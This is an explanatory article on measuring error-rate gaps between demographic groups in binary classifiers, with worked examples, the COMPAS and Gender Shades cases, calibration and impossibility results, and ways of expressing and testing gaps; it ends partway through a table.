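# Measuring performance gaps between groups in binary classifiers

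## What is being measured: error rates, groups and samples

A binary classifier is a procedure, usually a computer program fitted to past data, that sorts cases into two classes, such as spam or not spam, or likely to repay a loan or not. Banks, courts and hospitals use classifiers when they make decisions about people. Almost every classifier makes mistakes, and it may make more for some groups than for others. A group here is any set of people who share a recorded trait, such as sex, race or age band. Disaggregated evaluation means computing a classifier's performance separately for each group, and a gap is a difference in a performance rate between groups.

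Overall accuracy is a poor guide to gaps between groups because the largest group dominates it. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. In a test set of 100 people, a system is right about all 90 people from one group and wrong about all 10 from another. Its overall accuracy is 90%, even though its accuracy for the smaller group is zero.

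Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, judging the tests by how well they predict later performance at school or work, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues recount in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018). Two more recent investigations brought group-by-group testing of classifiers to wide attention. In 2016 the US newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by Larson, Mattu and colleagues, compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the following two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the conclusion that the tool was unfair.

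In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as female or male. Their test data were portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program had an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women, while none of the three programs exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. IBM's error rates were lower for groups defined by a single trait: 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people. Darker-skinned women are an intersectional group, meaning one that combines two or more traits. According to Barocas and colleagues, the companies responded by addressing the gaps, and in 2019 the US standards agency NIST ran its own group-by-group test of commercial face recognition. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who present *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, describe this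 kind of analysis as "becoming the accepted norm".

### From score to decision

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, often a probability between 0 and 1. They mark the case positive if the score is at or above a threshold and negative otherwise. "Positive" means the class the classifier is built to detect, which can be undesirable, as when it flags an email as spam or a defendant as likely to reoffend.

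Someone has to choose the threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that puts two emails in the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5 but only one, with a score of 0.99, at 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 works badly when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other or when positive cases are very rare. Lowering the threshold catches more of the truly positive cases but also causes more false alarms.

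The choice of threshold can also change the size of a gap. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low. ProPublica counted every score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating. A measured gap therefore describes a classifier at a particular threshold. Outsiders cannot always vary the threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru complained that the vendors they tested had fixed theirs and gave users no way to adjust them.

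### Four counts and the rates computed from them

Once the true outcome is known, every case falls into one of four cells. A true positive is a positive case that the classifier marks positive, and a false negative is a positive case that it marks negative. A false positive is a negative case that it marks positive, and a true negative is a negative case that it marks negative. The "true outcome" is the one in the records. In the COMPAS data, for instance, it was a new arrest, which is only a stand-in for a new crime.

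Consider an invented classifier and test data on 2,200 people, of whom 2,000 belong to Group A and 200 to Group B.

| | Group A: marked positive | Group A: marked negative | Group B: marked positive | Group B: marked negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 320 true positives | 80 false negatives | 14 true positives | 6 false negatives |
| Truly negative | 160 false positives | 1,440 true negatives | 18 false positives | 162 true negatives |

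The formulas for all the usual rates use the numbers of true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN).

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 400/2,000 = 0.20 | 20/200 = 0.10 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 1,760/2,000 = 0.88 | 176/200 = 0.88 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 320/400 = 0.80 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
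| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 80/400 = 0.20 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 160/1,600 = 0.10 | 18/180 = 0.10 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 320/480 = 0.67 | 14/32 = 0.44 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 1,440/1,520 = 0.95 | 162/168 = 0.96 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 480/2,000 = 0.24 | 32/200 = 0.16 |

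Medical writers call the TPR sensitivity, and machine-learning writers call it recall. PPV is also called precision, and specificity is 1 minus the FPR.

The rates differ in which people the denominator includes. The TPR is the proportion of truly positive people whom the classifier marked positive. The PPV is the proportion of people marked positive who are truly positive. The selection rate is the proportion of everyone in the group who was marked positive, regardless of true outcome.

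The classifier has the same accuracy and FPR in both groups. Its TPR is lower in Group B, and its PPV is much lower, since more than half of the people it marks positive in B are in fact negative. Part of the PPV gap comes from the base rates. Even if the classifier had caught 16 of B's 20 positive cases, matching A's TPR of 0.80, B's PPV would have been only 16/34, or 0.47, because B has so few positive cases relative to false positives. The equal accuracy is also less reassuring than it looks, because a rule that marked everybody negative would be right 80% of the time in A and 90% of the time in B, where it would be more accurate than the classifier. Pooling the groups would hide B's lower TPR almost completely. The combined TPR is 334/420, which also rounds to 0.80, because A supplies 400 of the 420 positive cases.

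Every figure in the table except the base rate depends on the threshold. Two other measures use the scores directly. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 are positive. These measures can show a different gap between groups than the threshold-dependent rates do. Sutariya and Petersen trained a classifier on chest X-rays and found a significant difference between racial groups in its specificity for the label "no finding", but no significant difference in AUC. The classifier ranked cases about equally well in each group, but the shared threshold produced different mixes of errors.

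### The test data and the population

Group B has 200 members in the test data, but its TPR is calculated from only the 20 who are truly positive. If the classifier had detected two more of them, the TPR would have been 0.80 in both groups. Two more detections in Group A would have raised its TPR by half a percentage point.

Whether this is a problem depends on whom the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. Barocas and colleagues distinguish evaluating what happened to a specific set of people from evaluating how a system may generally perform for those who encounter it. If only these 20 people matter, the classifier caught 70% of them and nothing needs to be estimated. More often, the test data are a sample, and the evaluator cares about a much larger population. The true gap is the gap in that whole population. Nobody observes it, so the evaluator estimates it with the measured gap,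 which is the gap in the test data.

Suppose the true TPR is 0.80 in both groups, so the true gap is zero. Random samples of 20 positive cases from Group B would contain 16 detections on average, and about 84% of the samples would contain between 14 and 18. A classifier that works equally well for both groups can thus easily produce a measured TPR of 0.70 in Group B. A classifier whose true TPR in B is 0.60 can produce the same result just as easily, and the true gap would then be twice the measured one.

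The standard error is the typical size of this chance error, defined as the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. For a rate p based on n independently sampled people, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). The true p is unknown, so evaluators use the measured rate instead. This gives √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02 for A's TPR and √(0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.10 for B's, which is as large as the gap between them. Because n is the denominator of the rate, not the size of the group, one group can have a fairly precise FPR and a very imprecise TPR. B's FPR is based on 180 people and has a standard error of 0.02. To estimate B's TPR with the same precision, the evaluator would need about 525 positive cases, which at a base rate of 0.10 requires testing about 5,250 members of Group B.

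The investigations that made disaggregated evaluation famous had little need for this arithmetic. They compared a few large groups and found obvious differences, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) observe in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. *Gender Shades* had about 270 darker-skinned women. If they are treated as a random sample, IBM's error rate for them has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, while the gap between them and lighter-skinned men was 34 points. But groups shrink quickly as evaluators combine traits. In the Adult income dataset, a common benchmark, Lum and colleagues found groups by race and gender with fewer than 50 members, and many groups by race and ten-year age band with exactly one. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), even a very large measured gap may be inconclusive when a group has only a few people.

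### Biased estimates and unfair classifiers

Chance error makes an estimate too high in some samples and too low in others. Statistical bias is the difference between an estimate's average over repeated samples and the true value. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) likewise contrasts systematic distortion with random error that balances out on average. Under random sampling, B's measured TPR is imprecise but has no statistical bias, because its average over many samples is the true TPR.

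A larger sample reduces the standard error but does not correct distortions caused by how the data were assembled. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in the construction of ProPublica's two-year dataset that inflated the share of reoffenders to 45.1%, where a simple correction gives 36.2%. The error also affected the PPV. It had little effect on the FPR and FNR, which are calculated within the non-reoffenders and the reoffenders respectively, and so depend much less on how many there are of each. The calculation can also introduce statistical bias, even when the data are sound. Lum and colleagues found that common ways of condensing many groups' rates into one number exaggerate the gaps on average.

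Lum and colleagues call the word "biased" overloaded. In everyday usage it describes a classifier that performs unjustifiably worse for some groups, but in statistics, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, it describes an estimator. An estimate without statistical bias may correctly show that a classifier serves one group badly, while a statistically biased estimate may suggest large gaps in a classifier that performs equally well for all groups.

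Even a true gap between groups is not enough to show that a classifier is unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a model which predicts as well as possible for every group will generally still have unequal rates, because the groups' circumstances, and therefore their data, differ. Accurate measurement does not guarantee fairness either. Mitchell and colleagues imagine perfectly measured crime data and note that it would still reflect social injustice, including in how a society defines crime.

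To measure a gap, an evaluator first chooses the groups to compare, the population the conclusion should cover and the error rate that matters for the decision. They obtain test data with each person's group and true outcome, count the true and false positives and negatives in each group, compute the rate and express the gap as a difference or a ratio. Next they estimate how much of the gap chance could explain and, if there are many groups, summarise the results. They can ask what produced the gap and whether it is unfair only after these steps.

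## Choosing which error rate to compare

In the example with two groups, both groups have the same accuracy, but their TPRs differ by 10 percentage points and their PPVs by 23, all calculated from the same 2,200 decisions. Before reporting a gap, an evaluator has to decide whose errors matter and know what besides the classifier's quality can change the chosen rate.

A group's base rate and the classifier's threshold can both change some measures. If some of the group's negative members were replaced with positive ones like those already in it, the base rate would rise, but the classifier would classify positive and negative members exactly as before. Some measures would still change because the proportions of positive and negative members had changed.

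| Measure | What equality between groups would mean | Changes with the base rate alone? | Changes with the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The classifier is right equally often | Usually | Yes |
| Selection rate | The classifier marks the same share of each group positive | Yes | Yes |
| TPR | The classifier finds the same share of truly positive people | No | Yes |
| FPR | The classifier wrongly marks the same share of truly negative people | No | Yes |
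| PPV | A positive mark is right equally often | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration | A given score means the same risk | Yes | No |
| AUC | The scores separate positive from negative people equally well within each group | No | No |

### Accuracy and selection rate

Accuracy gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, but they are seldom equally bad. In cancer screening, a false negative can be fatal, while a false positive usually leads to another test. Accuracy also depends on the group's base rate, p, as well as on how the classifier performs, because it equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR). Group A's accuracy is 0.88. If half of A were positive instead of a fifth, the same TPR and FPR would give 0.85.

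Sutariya and Petersen trained a classifier to recognise malignant skin lesions in a public image collection. Its accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but the differences seemed mainly to follow the subgroups' base rates, and its AUC did not differ significantly. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the classifier was worse at distinguishing malignant from benign lesions in some subgroups.

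A classifier can also have similar accuracy for two groups but err in opposite directions. The counts that ProPublica published for COMPAS give an accuracy of 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. But COMPAS rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders, and its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants.

The selection rate matters when a positive prediction gives someone a benefit, such as a job interview or a loan. Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity or statistical parity. The selection rate ignores true outcomes, so in the example even a classifier that made no errors would show a gap, selecting 20% of Group A and 10% of Group B. Whether that gap is objectionable depends on whether the evaluator trusts the recorded outcomes and accepts the difference between the groups as just. *Common fairness metrics*,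 a guide from the open-source software project Fairlearn, suggests demographic parity for data with known distortions. For example, if past managers underrated qualified women, a TPR computed from their ratings would reflect the same error. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

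Two groups can have equal selection rates even when applicants from one are chosen much less carefully. Fairlearn repeats a textbook example in which a company selects applicants from both groups at the same rate, but chooses diligently from the first and carelessly from the second. The second group's recruits then do worse at work, which gives the group a bad record.

### True and false positive rates

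A gap in the TPR concerns people who are truly positive, and a gap in the FPR concerns people who are truly negative. Whether an error harms them depends on how the prediction is used. In medicine, a false negative can leave a sick patient untreated. In a bail decision, a false negative benefits the defendant and puts the risk on the public, while a false positive may keep the defendant in jail. Chouldechova points out that a high-risk rating may be a benefit in courts that use risk scores to decide who receives extra support.

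Chouldechova also shows how a gap in error rates can produce a gap in punishment. Suppose a court gives everyone rated high risk the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, two groups' average penalties differ by the FPR gap multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. The COMPAS FPR gap was 21 percentage points. If the penalties were 0 and 100 days, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve 21 days more on average than white defendants who did not.

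Equalized odds requires both the TPR and the false positive rate to be equal across groups, while equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs. Fairlearn's guide recommends equal opportunity when missing a positive case does much more harm than an extra false alarm. However, a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity while raising false alarms far more often in one group. Both conditions assume that the recorded outcome is a good measure of the real one.

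### PPV and the base rate

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct. It matters to a judge or doctor who acts on those predictions. It also matters to the people predicted positive, because a larger share of them bear the consequences by mistake in the group with the lower PPV. A classifier has predictive parity when its PPV is the same for each group.

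The PPV falls steeply as positive cases become rarer, even if the classifier ranks people equally well. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting rare violence, gives approximate figures for a tool with an AUC of 0.70: a PPV of 70% when half the people are positive, 25% when a tenth are, and 10% when 3% are.

One equation ties the PPV to the error rates. In a group of N people, the classifier produces TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of the PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the FPR gives

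FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

For Group A this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.10, as in the table of rates. Suppose a developer wants Group B to match A's PPV of 0.67 and TPR of 0.80. B's base rate is 0.10, so p/(1 − p) is 0.111 instead of 0.25, and B's FPR would have to be 0.111 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.044. The classifier would find 16 of B's 20 positive cases, and to keep the PPV at two thirds it could make only 8 false positives among B's 180 negative members, compared with 18 now. Equalising the PPV and the TPR would therefore create a gap in the FPR, which is currently 0.10 for both groups.

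### Calibration

Calibration applies to scores before anyone sets a threshold. If a score of 0.3 corresponded to a 30% risk in one group and a 45% risk in another, a doctor who gave patients with equal scores the same treatment would undertreat the second group. Calibration within groups prevents this by requiring scores to match observed frequencies within each group. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so Chouldechova uses a weaker version, in which each score must correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group.

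A calibrated score can be uninformative. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) observe in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that a model giving every person their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also does not guarantee equal PPVs across groups. If everyone above the threshold scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in another, a calibrated score has PPVs of 0.9 and 0.6.

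Calibration also depends on the base rate, so a score that is equally strong evidence in two groups can imply different risks. If a score is four times as common among positive people as among negative people in both groups of the example, then by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of being positive by four. In Group A, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%. In Group B, they rise from 0.111 to 0.444, a probability of 31%.

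The expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary of calibration, is statistically biased upwards, and more so in small groups, even when the scores are equally well calibrated for everybody. It is computed by sorting people into bins by score, taking the absolute difference between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging these differences, with more weight on larger bins. Because the differences are absolute, chance deviations upwards and downwards do not cancel out. Suppose that everyone in a bin has a true risk of exactly 0.3 and a score of 0.3. The observed frequency will differ from 0.3 by about 0.01 on average if the bin holds 1,000 people, and by about 0.11 if it holds 10.

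Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, show how unequal group sizes can mislead an audit of calibration. They trained classifiers to detect malignant skin lesions in a Brazilian dataset with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. Several measures, including the ECE, indicated better calibration for light-skinned patients. The differences disappeared when the researchers reduced the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one. This did not prove that sample size had caused them, because smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect. The researchers then simulated a million cases with known calibration and found that the ECE rose when they shrank the test set to a tenth of its size. The effect was strongest when the scores were well calibrated, which is a problem because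 developers now often recalibrate their models before testing them.

Petersen and colleagues propose a replacement that subtracts the expected contribution of chance and adapts the number of bins to the data. In their simulations, it had less statistical bias than either correction alone.

### What cannot be equal at the same time

Chouldechova used the FPR equation to prove that if two groups have different base rates and a classifier has the same PPV in both at some threshold, then its FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across the groups at that threshold.

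The equation also shows that all three rates can match across the groups if the base rates are equal. They can also match if the classifier makes no false positives in either group, because the PPV is then 1 and the FPR is 0 whatever the base rates, and the FNRs can be equal too. The remaining exception is a classifier that finds no true positives, which is useless.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores. They set three conditions:

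- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for truly negative people.

They proved that a score can satisfy all three only if every outcome can be predicted perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If truly positive people have an average score of y and truly negative people have an average score of x, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, so x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). In the example, the base rates are 0.2 in Group A and 0.1 in Group B. If positive people average 0.6 in both groups, negative people must average 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 in Group A but 0.111 × 0.4 = 0.044 in Group B. When base rates differ, both groups can have the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect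 prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly satisfy the three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorems hold however the scores are produced, whether by human judges or computer programs.

Calibrated scores can lead to equal error rates, as *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows, although people sometimes take the impossibility theorems to rule this out. The theorems apply when both requirements concern the same output, but a developer may require calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the decisions made from them.

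If the classifier in the running example had found 16 of B's 20 positive cases, both groups would have had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10. Each person's score could then be the fraction of people who are truly positive among those in their group with the same mark. In Group A, people marked positive would score 0.67 and the rest 0.05. In Group B, the scores would be 0.47 and 0.02. These scores are calibrated in both groups, and any shared threshold between 0.06 and 0.47 reproduces the equal error rates. Kleinberg's theorem still holds, because the average score of truly positive people is 0.54 in A and 0.38 in B.

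Such a solution exists only if, in each group, the PPV is at least as high as the threshold and the NPV is higher than 1 minus the threshold. Its drawbacks are that the PPVs remain unequal and the scores may be much coarser than the data allow. Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method removed the error-rate gaps from COMPAS classifications while keeping the scores calibrated, so calibration did not make those gaps unavoidable.

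### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica and Northpointe had computed different rates from much the same data.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| Selection rate (rated higher risk) | 2,174/3,696 = 59% | 854/2,454 = 35% |
| FPR | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| FNR | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
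| PPV | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

Northpointe based its case on the PPV. By that measure, a judge who sees a higher-risk rating can draw about the same conclusion whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica quotes the company as saying that the false positive figures were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". Northpointe called the racial pattern a natural consequence of applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different distributions of scores. It also accused the reporters of neglecting base rates and setting the threshold too low.

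ProPublica defended its analysis from the defendants' perspective. COMPAS had classified more Black defendants as higher-risk than went on to reoffend, and fewer white defendants than did, so its errors tended to overstate risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. ProPublica also replied that raising the threshold widened the FPR ratio. Chouldechova likewise found substantial gaps in both error rates at the higher threshold that critics preferred.

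Chouldechova's equation explains much of the disagreement. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and TPR for white defendants as it had for Black defendants, its FPR for white defendants would have been 0.65 × 0.59 × 0.72, or about 27%. This is still far below the 45% for Black defendants, purely because a smaller share of white defendants in the data were rearrested. Chouldechova calculates that the FNR for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70% for their FPR to fall to that of white defendants while their PPV matched too. Chouldechova suggests that letting the PPVs differ may be better, for instance by using a different threshold for each group, since even a small difference in PPV leaves much more room to balance the error rates.

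The reporters sometimes confused the rates. ProPublica's reply describes 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom COMPAS misclassified, but it is the share of non-reoffending Black defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk. Of the Black defendants rated higher risk, 37% did not reoffend, against 41% of the white ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also cites the likelihood ratio (the TPR divided by the FPR), which was 1.61 for Black and 2.23 for white defendants. It infers that a white defendant rated higher risk was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with the same rating, but the PPV was higher for Black defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher-risk rating raises the odds of reoffending, and Black defendants started from higher odds.

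Northpointe was right that a gap in FPR does not by itself show that a tool scores equally risky people differently, but the gap may still be harmful and relevant. False positives harm people who would not have reoffended, and in Broward County the FPR for Black defendants was about twice that for white defendants. Different base rates explain how PPVs can be equal while FPRs are not, but they don't determine which measure a court should care about. The PPVs are also less reliable, because the data construction error identified in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* distorts them more than it does the FPR and FNR.

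### Ranking people and deciding about them

The AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from high to low. ProPublica reported that in Northpointe's own study, COMPAS scored 69% for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants on a closely related measure of ranking. COMPAS therefore ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, even though the groups' FPRs differed by 21 points.

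Many researchers replace the ROC curve with a precision-recall curve when positive cases are rare. This curve plots the PPV against the TPR, so it depends on the base rate, as the PPV does. Random scores give an area under the curve of about 0.20 in Group A and 0.10 in Group B, which makes the areas unsuitable for comparing the two groups.

Choosing between models by the area under a curve can also favour one group. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that swapping two neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order raises the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by the same amount wherever they lie. The area under the precision-recall curve rises more when the swap happens among high scores, which belong disproportionately to the group with the higher base rate. The researchers simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%,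 and repeatedly picked whichever small random reshuffling of the scores most improved the overall measure. Picking by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while picking by the precision-recall area improved it in the first group and worsened it in the second. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar, and the advantage to the group with the higher base rate was clearer where they were far apart.

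Precision gain rescales the PPV to remove the influence of the base rate. Its formula is (PPV − p)/[(1 − p) × PPV], which equals 1 − FPR/TPR by the FPR equation. In the running example, it is 0.88 for Group A and 0.86 for Group B, whereas the PPVs were 0.67 and 0.44. The remaining difference comes entirely from B's lower TPR. Sutariya and Petersen include the area under the corresponding curve in their toolbox, but warn that it is often undefined for small groups with few positive cases.

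Two groups can have the same AUC but different error rates at a given threshold, and those error rates matter to the people being classified. Suppose that in one group, five truly positive people score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, and five truly negative people score 0.65, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. In a second group, every score is 0.10 lower. The order within each group is the same, so both have an AUC of 0.88. If scores at or above the threshold are classified as positive, a threshold of 0.5 gives a TPR of 4/5 in the first group and 3/5 in the second, with an FPR of 1/5 in both. Raising the threshold to 0.6 closes the TPR gap, with 3/5 in both groups, but opens an FPR gap, with 1/5 in the first group and zero in the second.

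Comparing people across groups also shows the difference. A random positive person from the first group outranks a random negative person from the second 94% of the time, counting ties as half. A random positive person from the second group outranks a random negative person from the first 80% of the time.

Accurate scores can produce such a shift, just as miscalibrated ones can. Petersen and colleagues describe a model that predicts each person's true risk exactly in two groups with base rates of two thirds and one third. The groups have identical ROC curves, but a shared threshold corresponds to a different point on the curve for each group.

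This pattern explains why Sutariya and Petersen found a significant racial gap in specificity for "no finding" on chest X-rays, but not in AUC. They built a test set of 1,757 images, sampling up to 35 positive cases of each label from each of five racial groups, and chose the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. The ROC curves for Black and white patients were similar, but the shared threshold put the two groups at different points on those curves.

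The equal AUCs do not show that the classifier is fair to both groups. "No finding" is the positive class here, so a false positive is a patient with a disease whom the classifier labels healthy. AUC averages over all thresholds, but patients receive a decision made at one threshold, and those in the group with the lower specificity are more likely to have their disease overlooked even when the AUCs are equal. Equal AUCs do suggest changing the thresholds as a possible remedy. When the two groups' ROC curves coincide, separate thresholds can give both groups the same TPR and FPR without a better model. When one curve lies below the other, changing thresholds can equalise the rates only by giving up some performance in the better-served group.

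It is still useful to examine the scores themselves. Petersen and colleagues point out that the threshold may be unknown in advance or may change, and that a doctor may read a risk score without applying a fixed threshold. If only some thresholds are realistic, they suggest measuring the area under only the part of the curve that covers those thresholds. But where a hospital or court has chosen a threshold, the TPR and FPR at that threshold describe the errors people will face.

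## Expressing the gap: difference, ratio and comparison group

After choosing an error rate, an evaluator can express the gap between two groups as a difference or a ratio. In the running example, the classifier misses 20% of the truly positive people in Group A and 30% of those in Group B. The miss rates differ by 10 percentage points, and B's is 1.5 times A's. The corresponding TPRs are 80% and 70%, which also differ by 10 points, but B's TPR is 0.875 times A's.

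These figures can lead to opposite conclusions. Many researchers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of a serious gap, a convention borrowed from US employment law. The TPR ratio of 0.875 is above that threshold, but the ratio of A's miss rate to B's is 0.67, which is below it, even though both ratios come from the same 420 people.

### Differences, ratios and rare errors

A difference in miss rates translates into numbers of people. If the miss rate is 10 percentage points higher in group B than in group A, the classifier misses 100 more people in B than in A for every 1,000 truly positive members of each group. The difference is the same size whether the evaluator compares miss rates or detection rates.

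The gap shown by a ratio of rates depends on whether the evaluator counts misses or detections. The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of a miss are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 in Group A and 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 in Group B, so the odds ratio is 1.71. Counting detections instead gives an odds ratio of 0.58, which expresses the same gap because it is 1/1.71. However, readers easily take 1.71 to mean that a miss is 1.71 times as likely in Group B, when it is 1.5 times as likely.

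The choice matters most when errors are rare.

| Miss rate in A | Miss rate in B | Difference | Ratio of miss rates | Ratio of TPRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1.5 | 0.990 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 points | 1.5 | 0.999 |

In the last row, the gap has almost vanished when measured by the difference or the TPR ratio, but the ratio of miss rates has not changed. The better description depends partly on how many people the classifier will judge. A clinic that sees 50 truly positive patients from Group B each year would miss about one more every 20 years than if B's miss rate matched A's. A national programme that screens a million such patients would miss 1,000 more.

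Ratios of rare errors are also unstable. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's classifier had error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, a ratio of at least 43. If the men's rate were 0.4%, the ratio would double to 87, while the difference would grow by only 0.4 percentage points. The ratio is undefined when the comparison group has no errors, which happens often in small samples. A classifier that misses 5% of positive cases overall will miss none in 36% of samples of 20 positive cases.

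Moving the threshold can shrink the difference between two groups' rates while moving their ratio further from 1. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and their averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If the classifier selects the top half of all scores, it selects 54% of one group and 46% of the other, a difference of 8 points and a ratio of 0.85. If it selects only the top 5%, the selection rates are 6.0% and 4.0%, so the difference falls to 2 points and the ratio falls to 0.66. When a ratio moves away from 1 at a stricter threshold, as ProPublica found for the FPRs of COMPAS, the difference has not necessarily grown.

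### The sample size needed to detect a gap

*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third measure, the number of people an evaluator would have to test to detect the gap. The fewer people needed, the larger the gap counts as being.

The measures were compared using published results for five face recognition algorithms, tested on women and men of four races. For white women and men, a different algorithm does best on each measure.

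| Algorithm | Women missed | Men missed | Difference | Ratio | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | 13.8% | 9.56 points | 1.69 | 279 |
| 2 | 10.6% | 3.4% | 7.11 points | 3.07 | 205 |
| 3 | 9.9% | 2.9% | 7.00 points | 3.42 | 193 |
| 4 | 7.3% | 4.2% | 3.11 points | 1.74 | 946 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.00 points | 3.46 | 462 |

Algorithm 5 has the smallest difference, 3.00 points, but also the largest ratio, 3.46. Algorithm 1 has the smallest ratio, and Algorithm 4 needs the largest sample. Algorithm 5 has the lowest miss rates for both white women and white men. A buyer who chose by the smallest ratio would pick Algorithm 1, which has the highest miss rates for both. For Indian women and men, however, Algorithm 2 is best on all three measures, and its miss rates for the two sexes differ by only 0.11 points.

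For error rates ε₁ and ε₂, the approximate sample size needed in each group is

N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]².

The constants z_α and z_β come from the normal distribution and depend on the risks the evaluator accepts of finding a gap where none exists and of missing a real one. The published figures correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test (z_α = 1.645) and a 90% chance of detecting a real gap (z_β = 1.282). The formula uses arcsines because a measured rate varies more by chance when the true rate is near 50% than near 0 or 100%. Taking the arcsine of the square root of the rate stretches the scale near both ends, so that a given distance represents about the same amount of chance variation everywhere.

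In the running example, arcsin √0.30 is 0.580 and arcsin √0.20 is 0.464, a difference of 0.116. Squaring 2.927/0.116 and halving the result gives just over 318, which rounds up to 319. An evaluator would need 319 truly positive people from each group, but the test data contain only 20 from Group B.

Other pairs of rates show how the measure relates to differences and ratios.

| Error rates | Difference | Ratio | Sample size |
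|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 319 |
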